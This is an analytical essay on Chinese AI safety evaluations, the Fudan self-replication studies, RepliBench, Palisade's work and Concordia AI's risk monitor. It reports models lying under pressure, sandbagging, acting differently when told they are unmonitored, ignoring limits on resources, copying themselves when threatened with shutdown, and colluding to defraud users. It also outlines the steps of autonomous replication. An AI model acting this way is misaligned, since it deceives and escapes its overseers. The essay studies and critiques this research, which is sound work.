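The researchers tested honesty with MASK, a test whose code is hosted by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Neutral prompts first establish what a model believes, and other prompts then pressure it to state the opposite. For example, a model might acknowledge a company's data breach in a neutral conversation but deny it when acting as the company's spokesperson. The honesty score is the share of clear cases in which the model sticks to its belief.

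Claude Sonnet 4 scored 93.5 percent for honesty and DeepSeek-V3 scored 45.2 percent. The yellow line is 40 percent, so DeepSeek-V3 is in the green zone even though it contradicted itself in more than half of the clear cases. That is a very generous standard. The scores are still useful because they show that a model can be knowledgeable without being honest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4 in its stated beliefs, but its honesty score was only 48.7 percent.

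A second test measured sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming to hide an ability. The researchers told each model to aim for a particular score on 200 general-knowledge questions, then checked how close its score came to the target. This shows whether a model can underperform on request, which isn't necessarily a sign of scheming. The test can't detect spontaneous sandbagging, which would be much more worrying.

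The test for "uncontrolled AI research" is similarly narrow. The researchers told models either that developers were monitoring their answers or that nobody was, then tried to get harmful answers from them. They did not ask the models to carry out research. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 13 percent of multi-turn attacks when told it was monitored and 35 percent when told it was not. The 22-point gap gives a safety score of 0.78, below the yellow line of 0.8.

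The abstract nevertheless reports that no model crossed the yellow line in this area. The researchers gave more weight to a second test, in which models judged the safety of answers from SafeRLHF, a Peking University dataset. Several models judged more strictly when told that developers were monitoring them, but none became noticeably more lenient, which would have been the warning sign. The researchers considered this test closer to real AI development. That is a reasonable argument for an overall green rating, but DeepSeek-R1 still crossed one of the two lines they had proposed.

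To test for self-replication, the researchers placed an agent on a computer cluster and told it to keep an overloaded service running well. They didn't tell it to copy itself, although launching more copies would solve the problem. Fudan University's earlier experiments had mainly examined whether models could copy themselves, while this test was meant to show whether they would do so without being told to.

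Claude Sonnet 4 launched copies in all ten trials but never more than the task required. Qwen-2.5-72B launched too many every time, for a total of 66. But launching copies is a normal way to run a busy service, so the results may reflect wastefulness more than any tendency to escape control.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told the agents not to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made no copies, but Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, still made them in nine of ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the restriction in all ten, though the researchers describe its behaviour as conservative because it never made too many copies.

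The researchers also told agents they would be shut down if they failed. Under this threat, o4-mini copied itself in three trials, compared with two under the restriction alone. The researchers suggest that pressure to survive made it more willing to break the rules, but a difference of one trial in ten is very weak evidence.

In the collusion experiment, 10 fraudulent agents operated on a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users played by a Qwen model. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41 percent of the users when they could coordinate and 17 percent when they worked alone. Real people might be easier or harder to fool than Qwen, so the 41 percent figure doesn't predict how many of them would be defrauded. But the difference between the two rates suggests that testing agents one at a time can miss a large part of the risk.

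The researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 was the most dangerous model in the fraud test and that Qwen models were the most prone to uncontrolled copying. These results give little support to any suspicion abroad that the government-backed laboratory favours Chinese models.

### How hard the researchers pushed the models

Tests of dangerous capabilities can easily underestimate a model, because a determined attacker can try many prompts, add tools and spend weeks on a problem. On CyBench, each model got one run per challenge, with at most 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer. The researchers also ran several biology tests without the external tools that the tests were designed for. They acknowledge in the July report that their methods may have understated the risks.

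The researchers tested models more thoroughly on PACEbench, their own cyberattack benchmark, allowing five attempts at each task and up to 150 steps per attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, but no model completed an attack that required breaking into several computers in sequence, and none got past a well-configured firewall. These failures are stronger evidence of a limit on the models' abilities than the CyBench scores, although better tools could still have changed the result.

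The tests are therefore more useful for showing that a model has a dangerous ability than for showing that it lacks one. This matters most for the green ratings, which foreign companies could mistake for evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

### What changed in version 1.5

The second round covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Eight are Chinese, from a wider range of companies than before. Version 1.5 updates five areas and leaves the biology, chemistry and collusion tests unchanged. Its summary table describes the experiments but, unlike the July table, doesn't assign them zones.

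The researchers expanded PACEbench from 15 to 32 environments and gave more weight to attacks on several computers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 33.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 at 28.0 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 41.7 percent in July, but on an easier version of the test. No model took part in both rounds, so the lower scores don't show that newer models are worse at hacking.

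It is also unclear whether models can now get past good defences. The researchers write that no model succeeded against any of the three up-to-date firewalls, but their results table gives GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 scores of 0.333 in that category, or one success in three. The three models' overall scores include these successes. If the table is right, the researchers are wrong to conclude that the firewalls stopped every model.

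The update's persuasion tests measure only how well models persuade other models. Newer reasoning models were much better at this than earlier ones. Without a new human experiment, it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to persuading people.

The new work on deception concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. The researchers found that making 1 to 5 percent of the training data bad examples could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only slightly. A developer that buys or collects large amounts of training data could easily miss contamination on that scale.

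Another new experiment deals with "mis-evolution", in which agents become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools. For example, an agent might record that a shortcut earned it a good rating and keep using the shortcut where it does harm, or write a tool with a security flaw and reuse it in later tasks. Adding safety reminders to the agents' instructions gave only superficial protection. This result matters to companies that test an agent once, before it has accumulated any memory, and then run it for months.

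The researchers also observed agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They wanted to see whether the agents would pick up unsafe behaviour from other agents' posts, and concluded that taking part "may not lead to degradation of safety performance".

For self-replication, they added a scenario in which resources are limited and the agent faces repeated threats of termination. This is closer to the loss-of-control scenarios that worry safety researchers than the July task was, because in that task copying itself was a sensible way for the agent to do the job.

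### The proposed safeguards

The July report mostly measured risks, while version 1.5 also proposes ways to reduce them. In its cybersecurity proposal, a "red team" agent attacks a system and reports how it got in, then a "blue team" agent uses the report to find the flaw and write a patch. The cycle then repeats.

A patch counts as a true success only if the attack fails and the service still works. This prevents the blue team from succeeding by breaking the website. The method requires no extra training, so a foreign company could try it with whichever model it already uses.

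The researchers also propose a training method meant to make models harder to persuade. It reduced shifts in the model's opinions by up to 62.36 percent without weakening its general abilities. Because the method protects models from persuasion, it would do more to protect AI agents from one another than to protect people.

The proposals for deception and mis-evolution are much less complete. Cleaner training data made the models slightly more honest, and much of the unsafe behaviour continued despite the safety reminders. The researchers report these weak results openly, which makes their stronger claims for the other two methods somewhat more credible.

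### Whether outsiders could repeat the tests

Much of the July work would be easy to repeat. CyBench, WMDP, MASK and several of the biology tests are public, and the researchers ran many of the tests with Inspect, free British software. They also report many of their settings, such as how much randomness they allowed in the answers.

Other parts of the tests would be harder to repeat. Some of the July hacking tasks ran on a commercial Chinese training platform, but for version 1.5 the researchers moved everything to isolated local systems. The self-replication tests need a similar cluster, and a new persuasion experiment would need thousands of participants. Companies may also withdraw the older proprietary models.

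Mistakes in the reports are another obstacle. The printed formula for the July sandbagging score gives every model at least 0.85, but the text describes some models as close to the 0.4 threshold. The formula also gives lower scores to models that resist sandbagging better. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who used the formula would get the wrong scores. This error and the contradictory firewall results give foreign researchers good reason to check the tables before citing the reports' conclusions.

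### Readers abroad

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the July report in issue 422 of his newsletter, Import AI. He emphasised that the Chinese researchers worried about similar risks to their Western counterparts, despite their countries' different political systems. He wrote that their findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs".

Some of this similarity in results arises because the researchers took the honesty test and much of the hazardous-knowledge testing from existing benchmarks, adapted other tests from OpenAI's public collection and included ten Western models. The choice of subjects is better evidence for Clark's view, because the laboratory could have concentrated on others, such as political content, but examined weapons, deception and loss of control.

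A few days after the report came out, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) challenged the broader idea that Chinese and Western views of AI safety were converging. In discussing this idea, it named Clark, as well as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It argued that fundamental differences remained and that China's new plan for global AI governance made it more important to be clear about them.

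The two views are compatible. Clark was describing one laboratory's research, while China Media Project was discussing China's role in shaping AI worldwide. Scientists in Shanghai can share Anthropic's concerns about bioweapons while the Chinese government also uses "AI safety" to mean control of political speech. The July report is good evidence about the scientists but provides little evidence about the government's priorities.

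Clark's article shows that someone senior at a leading American developer noticed the work and took its findings seriously, but not that Anthropic changed a test or a safeguard because of it. According to Zhou Bowen's web page, international safety institutions have adopted the report. This would be stronger evidence if the page named them.

Foreign researchers can gain the most from the human persuasion results and the scores for Chinese models, because Anthropic and OpenAI can test their own models more thoroughly than an outside laboratory can. A European company choosing between Qwen and Llama, for example, could learn from the July tests that Qwen-2.5-72B was more likely to launch unnecessary copies of itself, and could limit the agent's access to computing resources before using it.

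## Fudan University's self-replication study and the replies to it

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available AI models could make working copies of themselves. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), called this an early signal for "rogue AIs", and British and American newspapers and news sites covered the study. The obvious objection is that copying software on a computer you already control falls far short of escaping human control.

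The "red line" here refers to international statements on AI safety, including one in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao said that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval. It isn't one from the Shanghai framework, which came out later.

### What the researchers did

OpenAI and Google had already tested some of their own models on tasks related to self-replication and rated the risk at the lowest level. The Fudan researchers wanted to know whether weaker models could fully replicate themselves. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion. The experiment required open-weight models like these because a copy of a system that relied on OpenAI's servers would stop working as soon as OpenAI switched them off.

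A language model only produces text, so the researchers connected each model to an agent scaffold, software that turns the model's text into computer commands and returns the results to the model. The scaffold also prompted the model to list the information it still lacked and to plan three steps ahead. The researchers then told the system to replicate itself on the same machine and did not intervene.

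A trial counted as a success if, without human help, the model made a separate copy that worked like the original and kept running. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten, the 90 and 50 percent reported in the paper's abstract. With so few trials, the true rates could plausibly be from about 60 to 98 percent for Qwen and 24 to 76 percent for Llama. The gap between the two models is therefore unreliable, but this matters little for the main claim, since a few clear successes are enough to show that a model can copy itself.

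Neither model ever refused the task. In three of the failed trials, Llama failed to identify what a working copy needed. In another, the system shut down its own model while trying to resolve a conflict with other software.

The researchers also reported that a system could avoid being shut down by copying itself. In that experiment, they had added code that detected a shutdown signal and ordered the system to copy itself first. This shows what a malicious operator could arrange, but the model was following an order and showed no sign of self-preservation. In another experiment, they told a system to copy itself and have the copy make another copy. They reported successes in both experiments but gave no success rates.

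### Why copying is not escaping

In 2023 METR, the American evaluation group, had described a much harder test of replication "in the wild", in which an agent would have to make money or find other resources, use them to get computing power, install itself on the new machines and change its approach when something failed. The Fudan systems started with the model, the code, the startup scripts and a machine powerful enough to run two copies. In an earlier version of the experiment, a system copied itself to a second computer on a local network, but the ten counted trials with each model took place on one isolated machine. Pan and colleagues left for future work the question of whether a system could acquire its own resources.

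The Fudan researchers write that they used almost the same method as OpenAI and Google, but the tasks were different, which also weakens their comparison. One of OpenAI's tasks, for example, was to build a web service that checked users through the Bitcoin network. A model could easily fail at that and still start a second copy of itself from a folder of prepared files. The Fudan result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had misjudged its model.

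It is also unclear how much the researchers' changes to the scaffold mattered. In the paper, they call the changes slight, but on the project's website, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, they credit a "novel capability elicitation technique" with solving a problem that had been open for 80 years. Improving a scaffold is a legitimate way to find out what a model can do, but the more the improvement mattered, the less the study followed the companies' method.

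The abstract warns that AI systems could take over more devices, "form an AI species" and collude against people. This goes well beyond the experiment, which did not test whether a copy could spread to defended machines or survive attempts to remove it.

### The authors' best reply

The Fudan group answered part of this objection three months later in a larger study of 32 models, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). This time each system had to log in to a service to obtain a separate software environment, transfer its files there, install missing software and start the copy. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials. Mistral Large and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest success rate, at seven in ten. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, small enough to run on a good personal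 computer, succeeded three times in ten.

The researchers argue that self-replication is "not a simple copy-and-paste", because the copy has to run by itself, accept new instructions and be able to replicate again. They treat obtaining computing power as a separate ability, and state that they supplied it. In their view, an agent may not need to break into other machines, because people increasingly give agents access to them, and an agent can also come across login details by accident.

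This is a good argument, and it has become stronger as more companies let agents manage their servers. But it supports a narrower claim than the one in the 2024 abstract. The testers gave each system its login details, both environments were on one physical server, and a copy only had to answer a greeting to count as a success. It didn't have to hide, resist removal or pay for anything.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers also describe a system that copied itself "without explicit instructions". They gave a Qwen model a file with a notice that it would be permanently shut down for an upgrade, and asked it to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes. The model responded by copying itself to another server. But telling it to keep the system running was close to telling it to copy itself, and the researchers describe only one such trial.

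The studies still show that by 2024 some ordinary open-weight models could, when told to, install and start a complete working copy of themselves on a computer they were allowed to use. This was worth knowing, especially since the models never refused. The studies don't establish that AI could escape from its operators or keep itself running without them.

### RepliBench and the harder steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* takes the opposite approach. Instead of asking for one complete replication, the institute divided the problem into four abilities and tested each with its own tasks, 20 groups of them in all:

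- obtaining the model's weights, including from behind security measures
- obtaining money or computing power
- installing and running a copy on new machines
- keeping access to those machines and avoiding human control

In the first round, the best of the seven models had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine groups. Models were good at renting computers through providers' websites. They failed completely at a simulated identity check, which required a fake photo and a matching identity document, and struggled to build lasting deployments from scratch.

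Progress since then has been fast. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The later steps, running copies on new machines and keeping them there, were still the hardest.

Much weaker models had managed to install and run copies of themselves in the Fudan study, most likely because its tasks were easier. The Fudan systems could read through a project folder that already held the scripts for starting the model, whereas RepliBench includes building a robust deployment from scratch and getting a copy to repeat the process across a network.

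A complete run like Fudan's proves that an agent can do all the steps in sequence, but only in the easy version of the task that the testers chose. RepliBench covers more of the real problem, but an agent that can do each step separately may still fail to do them in a row. If an agent had a 60 percent chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. The institute therefore uses RepliBench mainly as evidence that a model can't replicate on its own. A model that fails some of the necessary tasks probably can't, but passing them all wouldn't prove that it can.

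### From ability to tendency

Later Chinese work studies when agents copy themselves without being told to, rather than whether they can. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Laboratory tests agents on an overloaded service, citing both the Fudan work and RepliBench. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) applies a similar idea to 21 models and combines the frequency and extent of excessive copying into a risk score. More than half of the agents showed a strong tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressures such as a threat of termination.

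The British institute reached a different conclusion in its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, finding no evidence so far of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The disagreement is partly about definitions. A model that starts too many copies may just be wasteful, but the institute defines self-replication as making copies without an explicit prompt, and some of the Chinese results would meet that definition if it is read literally.

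It isn't clear whether the institute rejected those results or hadn't considered them. The trends report relies mainly on the institute's own tests and doesn't claim to review the literature. It also leaves out a similar 2024 example cited by Americans, in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to other servers when told they would be replaced. There is therefore no particular reason to suspect a bias against Chinese work.

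### Whether Western studies cite the Chinese ones

The clearest citation is in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, an American non-profit. Air, Volkov and colleagues credit the 2025 Fudan paper with showing that replication was "within reach of open-weight models". They correctly report the Fudan paper's 70 percent success rate for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and note that the agent had direct access to the target. They also cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* for its findings on the tendency to self-replicate, and RepliBench for breaking the ability to do so into parts.

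Palisade made substantial use of the Fudan work, designing its experiment around what the earlier studies had left out. Its agents had to break into the target machine before copying anything to it, and some of the copies then attacked further machines. The most successful agent, Claude Opus 4.6, completed the task in 81 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but it copied a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. The best open-weight model copied itself, with a success rate of 33 percent.

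Palisade's targets were deliberately vulnerable and had no other defences, so its experiment still doesn't show that a model could survive in the real world. Jeff Watkins, a technology executive interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, added that copying a full language model takes far more resources than spreading a small computer worm. But Palisade's experiment removed one of the main objections to Fudan's, that the testers had handed over access.

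| Study | What the agent had to do | What the testers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Start a working copy on the same machine | Files, computing power and access |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Log in, move to a separate environment and start a copy | Files, computing power and login details |
| AI Security Institute | Complete separate tasks, from getting money to keeping access | A simulated setting for each task |
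| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Break into a machine and start a copy there | Files and a vulnerable target |

The Fudan researchers had urged developers to train models to refuse requests to replicate. In Palisade's tests, the largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs. Alibaba may not have trained it to refuse replication specifically, because the request also involved hacking, which many developers train models to refuse anyway.

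There is less evidence that other Western studies cite the Fudan work. The British institute's summary of RepliBench mentions earlier tests of whether agents can copy weights between machines, which would fit the Fudan work, but it doesn't name the researchers. It is also unclear whether *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites Fudan. The same is true of an Anthropic study from October 2026, which Reuters covered in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026).

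*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that Anthropic's researchers had the Chinese model GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model across eight devices on an isolated network, and that it reached all eight in four of five runs. This wouldn't count as self-replication by Fudan's definition, because GLM-5.2 copied another model rather than itself.

*Evaluation Faking* (2025), by a team that overlaps with the Fudan authors, examines models that behave more safely when they recognise a test. It offers a second, weaker check on whether Chinese research is cited abroad. The British institute discusses the same problem in its trends report and found a few cases in its own transcripts where models noticed a test and acted differently. That passage refers to "existing research" without naming any, Chinese or Western.

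### What the press made of it

The first wave of coverage came in early 2025. In The Independent, *AI crosses ‘red line’ after learning to replicate itself* (Cuthbertson, 2025) attributed this to "an advanced artificial intelligence system". But the models hadn't learned to replicate during the experiment, and the researchers had stressed that these were not the most advanced ones. The headline of Space.com's *AI can now replicate itself* called the result a milestone that had experts "terrified". The technology site BGR questioned whether anyone should tell an AI to clone itself just to see if it could.

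Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) still contained a mistake a year and a half later. It reported that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". In the 2025 paper, those 11 had received a direct order to replicate. The researchers gave the prompt about being killed to only one model, one time, and it kept itself running by setting up a program to restart it. The error makes obedience look like self-preservation. Wired also described newer experiments in which Pan's models broke into remote systems and copied themselves to gain resources, which would bring his work closer to Palisade's.

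Despite the attention, the Fudan group didn't get lasting credit. When Palisade published its results in May 2026, the Euronews article *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) described them as reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication. Palisade itself claimed only to be the first to combine hacking with a complete replication. Live Science reported that narrower claim but didn't mention the Fudan study, which it had covered the year before.

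### Use in arguments for red lines

The result was useful to campaigners for limits on AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, said that "we just crossed a red line" and pointed out that it hadn't taken a cutting-edge model. Fudan University quotes him on the project's website and describes CeSIA as France's AI safety institute, although it is a non-profit, not the government's institute. The university also quotes a biologist at Tufts University and a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam who mentioned AI self-replication in their own work or comments, so the finding had reached researchers outside computer science.

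The group's claims about policymakers are harder to assess, because they are its own accounts and don't identify any decision that changed. It says that the British prime minister's AI adviser expressed concern to its members, and that it advanced an international consensus on replication risks with Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the Paris summit in February 2025.

Company rules on self-replication have, if anything, loosened. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the risks it tracks to a research category in 2025, so it no longer holds up a release. Anthropic's first change came before the Fudan paper, and the companies may have had good reasons for the later ones, but there is no sign that the paper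 persuaded either company to tighten its rules.

### Whether alarming results travel further than tools

The Fudan study reached far more people abroad than BeaverTails did, but Microsoft and the guard developers put BeaverTails to more practical use. The Fudan researchers published their scaffold's design so that others could build on it, but Palisade used other agent software. Palisade took from the Fudan study a starting point and a list of things still to be shown.

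The study's subject probably explains its publicity better than its Chinese origin does. Palisade's American study produced similar headlines, and a paper on labelling harmful answers would be unlikely to make The Independent wherever it came from. Training a model on a dataset also requires at least opening the files, whereas people can repeat a dramatic result without reading the method, as the coverage of the shutdown prompt shows.

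## Concordia AI's reports and risk monitor as a source on China

Most foreign readers learned about the Fudan study from newspapers, which got parts of it wrong. People abroad who want an overview of the field often turn to Concordia AI, a more careful intermediary. This Beijing social enterprise, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework, publishes a survey, a newsletter and a database of papers in English. It also runs a monitor that scores models for frontier risks. Foreigners can now follow Chinese safety work without reading Chinese, but many of their accounts depend on Concordia's choices.

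### The survey and the paper database

Concordia published editions of its survey, *The State of AI Safety in China*, in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The 2024 edition has 107 slides and covers technical research, Chinese policy at home and abroad, company practices, and what experts and the public think about AI risk.

Concordia took its scope from the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which focused on the most capable general-purpose models and on narrower models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The survey leaves out autonomous weapons, data security and the protection of model weights from theft. Concordia sorted the papers in its database using categories adapted from Dan Hendrycks, the American researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety. The categories include alignment (getting a model to behave in ways that benefit people),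 robustness (making it hard to trick or disrupt) and interpretability (explaining how it works internally).

These categories make it easy to compare Chinese research with Western research. They also select the Chinese work that most resembles Western work, so the two fields may look more alike than they are. In the same edition, Concordia reported that Chinese industry associations were working mainly on content and data security and much less on frontier risks, a focus that the database alone does not show.

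The selection rules can affect the findings too. Concordia found little Chinese research on interpretability in 2024, but noted that much of this research uses models too small to qualify for the database, so the shortage may be less serious than it looks.

To judge the quality of the research, Concordia also checked whether the senior researchers in its 11 key groups had a best-paper award or nomination from a leading machine learning conference, or a place on a Stanford list of the top 2 percent of scientists in their field. Eight groups had at least one such researcher, and Concordia inferred that their safety research was likely to be good. This inference is weak because scientists can earn these honours for work unrelated to safety. Concordia accepts that the measures are incomplete and out of date, and encourages readers to judge the papers for themselves.

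The 2026 edition, which has an interactive website, lists more than twice as many key groups. If Concordia still selects groups by a minimum number of papers, part of this increase follows from the increase in papers, because groups that publish more are more likely to reach the minimum.

More papers don't necessarily mean more independent researchers. EconoTimes cites Concordia's figures alongside an October 2026 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, in which Nick Corvino argues that safety researchers outside established institutions have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Concordia's figures and Corvino's claim can both be right, because most of the key groups are at universities.

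### The newsletter

Between surveys, Concordia AI reports on policy and research in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In September and October 2026 it published an issue about every two weeks, on subjects such as China's new export controls, ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's attempts to stop agents from gaming their rewards.

The newsletter is most useful for Chinese documents that few people abroad would otherwise find. *AI Safety in China #26*, for example, described a February 2026 update to the safety benchmark of CAICT, the state institute that assesses companies' models. The original benchmark covered harmful content, attacks on models and the safety of applications. CAICT added tests for particular industries, such as energy, and for frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. A foreign analyst could learn from this that a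 state body had begun to test for some of the same dangers as Western safety institutes.

Concordia also reports evidence that Chinese institutions are less worried about frontier risks. Issue 24 of AI Safety in China covered a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The same issue noted that China's arms control white paper discussed combining AI with dual-use chemicals but not the other ways AI could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Concordia could have left out both points if it wanted only to persuade foreigners that China takes these risks seriously.

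### How the Risk Index works

Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. Concordia argued that developers assess their own models without a common standard or independent checks, and that one-off tests by outsiders don't show how risks change over time. The first report covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

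Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score for each kind of risk. The capability score comes from tests of what the model knows and can do, such as finding flaws in software. The safety score comes from tests of its safeguards, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines the two into a Risk Index, which rises with dangerous capability and falls with better safeguards.

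The example below shows the idea with invented scores and a simplified formula that isn't Concordia's own:

index = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

| Model | Capability | Safety | Index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80 | 90 | 8 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 30 |

Model A is more capable, but model B has the higher index because its safeguards are much weaker. If A's developer releases a new version with a capability score of 90 and a safety score of 80, A's index more than doubles to 18, although neither score has changed by more than 10 points. A small loss of safety can therefore have a large effect on the index of a well-protected model.

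A single index can also hide important differences. In this example, a third model with a capability score of 36 and a safety score of 50 would also have an index of 18. That model might not be capable enough to help anyone make a weapon, while the new version of A could be very useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. Anyone who relies on the index should check the two scores behind it.

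Concordia partly addresses this with its Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Models A and B are both on it, because A is more capable and B is less safe. A model with a capability of 55 and a safety score of 60 would not be, because B is more capable and less safe. In the first report, most of the models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

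The safety score is hardest to interpret for open-weight models. Concordia found them generally about as safe as proprietary models, except in biology, where their safety scores were notably lower. But if someone trained away model A's refusals and its safety score fell from 90 to 20, its index would rise from 8 to 64. An index based on the model as released can therefore greatly understate the risk, unless the formula accounts for tampering.

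### What the first report found

Over the year before the first report, the highest Risk Index rose in all four areas:

| Area | Increase in the highest index |
|---|---:|
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These figures are easy to misread because Concordia measured the highest index that any model had reached so far, which can't fall. Suppose the riskiest new models in four successive quarters had indices of 40, 52, 45 and 38. The measure would have risen by 30 percent over the year, even though the riskiest new models had been getting safer since the second quarter.

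Concordia did find that models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen family had become safer after an early rise in their risk indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. As in the Shanghai laboratory's tests, the results don't suggest that the testers favoured Chinese companies.

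Capability grew most clearly in hacking. The top score on one test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. On CyBench, a set of hacking challenges that the Shanghai researchers also used, the top score rose from 25 to 40. If Concordia used all 40 challenges, a score of 40 means the best model solved 16, one fewer than it would take to cross the Shanghai framework's yellow line.

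In biology, four models beat human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and two beat them on questions about DNA cloning. The findings on safeguards depended heavily on the test. On SciKnowEval, 40 percent of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful biology requests, but on SOSBench only 15 percent did. The exact shares are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would refuse a real attacker. Concordia's broader conclusion that many models had poor safeguards is better supported, because 35 percent of models refused less than half of the requests on SciKnowEval, and the same share refused less than a fifth on SOSBench.

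The evidence on loss of control is more indirect. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign, since a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. On MASK, the honesty test that the Shanghai researchers also used, only four models scored above 80 and 30 percent scored below 50. But a model can lie for a user without any tendency to resist control. The 50 percent increase in this area, the most alarming of the four figures, is probably also the least certain.

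### The 2026 updates

Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, released in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its risk monitor at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

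That increase is far greater than any in the first report, and gains on the 2025 tests could hardly explain it. The best model had already scored 88 on a test of cyberattack knowledge, so a perfect score would be only about 14 percent higher. Even on CyBench, a perfect score would be only two and a half times the earlier record. Weaker safeguards are also unlikely to explain the misuse risks, since Concordia had reported an improvement in May. Part of the increase probably comes from harder tests or a new way of calculating the index. If so, putting the 2025 and 2026 figures on one graph would be a mistake.

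The risk had very likely grown too, which would fit Z.AI's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in the same month. The announcement about the threshold is harder to assess, because how informative a threshold is depends on why it was set at that level. The Shanghai researchers based one of their biology thresholds on the error rate of human experts, which other scientists can at least dispute. A threshold on a combined index is harder to connect to a particular danger.

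### Western tests in a Chinese monitor

Many of the tests in the monitor come from the United States. Stanford researchers developed CyBench, and the Center for AI Safety helped develop MASK and WMDP. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed StrongREJECT, which Concordia uses to measure how well models withstand 31 methods of bypassing their safeguards. SciKnowEval, however, came from Zhejiang University in China.

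This makes Concordia's results easier for people outside China to accept. A sceptic can run the same test on the same open-weight model and check whether the score is roughly right. The tests also weren't designed to suit Chinese developers or to enforce Chinese rules on political speech.

The monitor measures the models independently, but its measure of what is dangerous comes from other organisations' public tests. If an American test leaves out an important way of misusing a model, Concordia's score will leave it out too. The questions in public tests can also end up in a model's training data and raise its score. This would affect Concordia's results and a Western laboratory's in the same way, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

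Agreement between Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both reported that o4-mini beat human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but Concordia ran the biology tests for the Shanghai report.

Western developers already run many of these tests on their own models, so the monitor is most useful for comparing Chinese models with one another and with Western ones. American companies have a practical reason to want these comparisons, because some of them use Chinese models. Maxwell reports that Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer service agent and that the coding company Cursor has used a version of Kimi. Maxwell also reports that the US government was considering requiring companies to disclose such use.

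### Who uses Concordia's work

Concordia's own list of readers shows that influential people noticed its first survey. Tse shared it at the Bletchley summit. Besides Brookings and Google DeepMind, Concordia briefed organisations including the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the Frontier Model Forum and the Tony Blair Institute. Concordia also lists coverage in Politico and Sixth Tone, but Sixth Tone is an English-language outlet in Shanghai, so its coverage doesn't count as use outside China.

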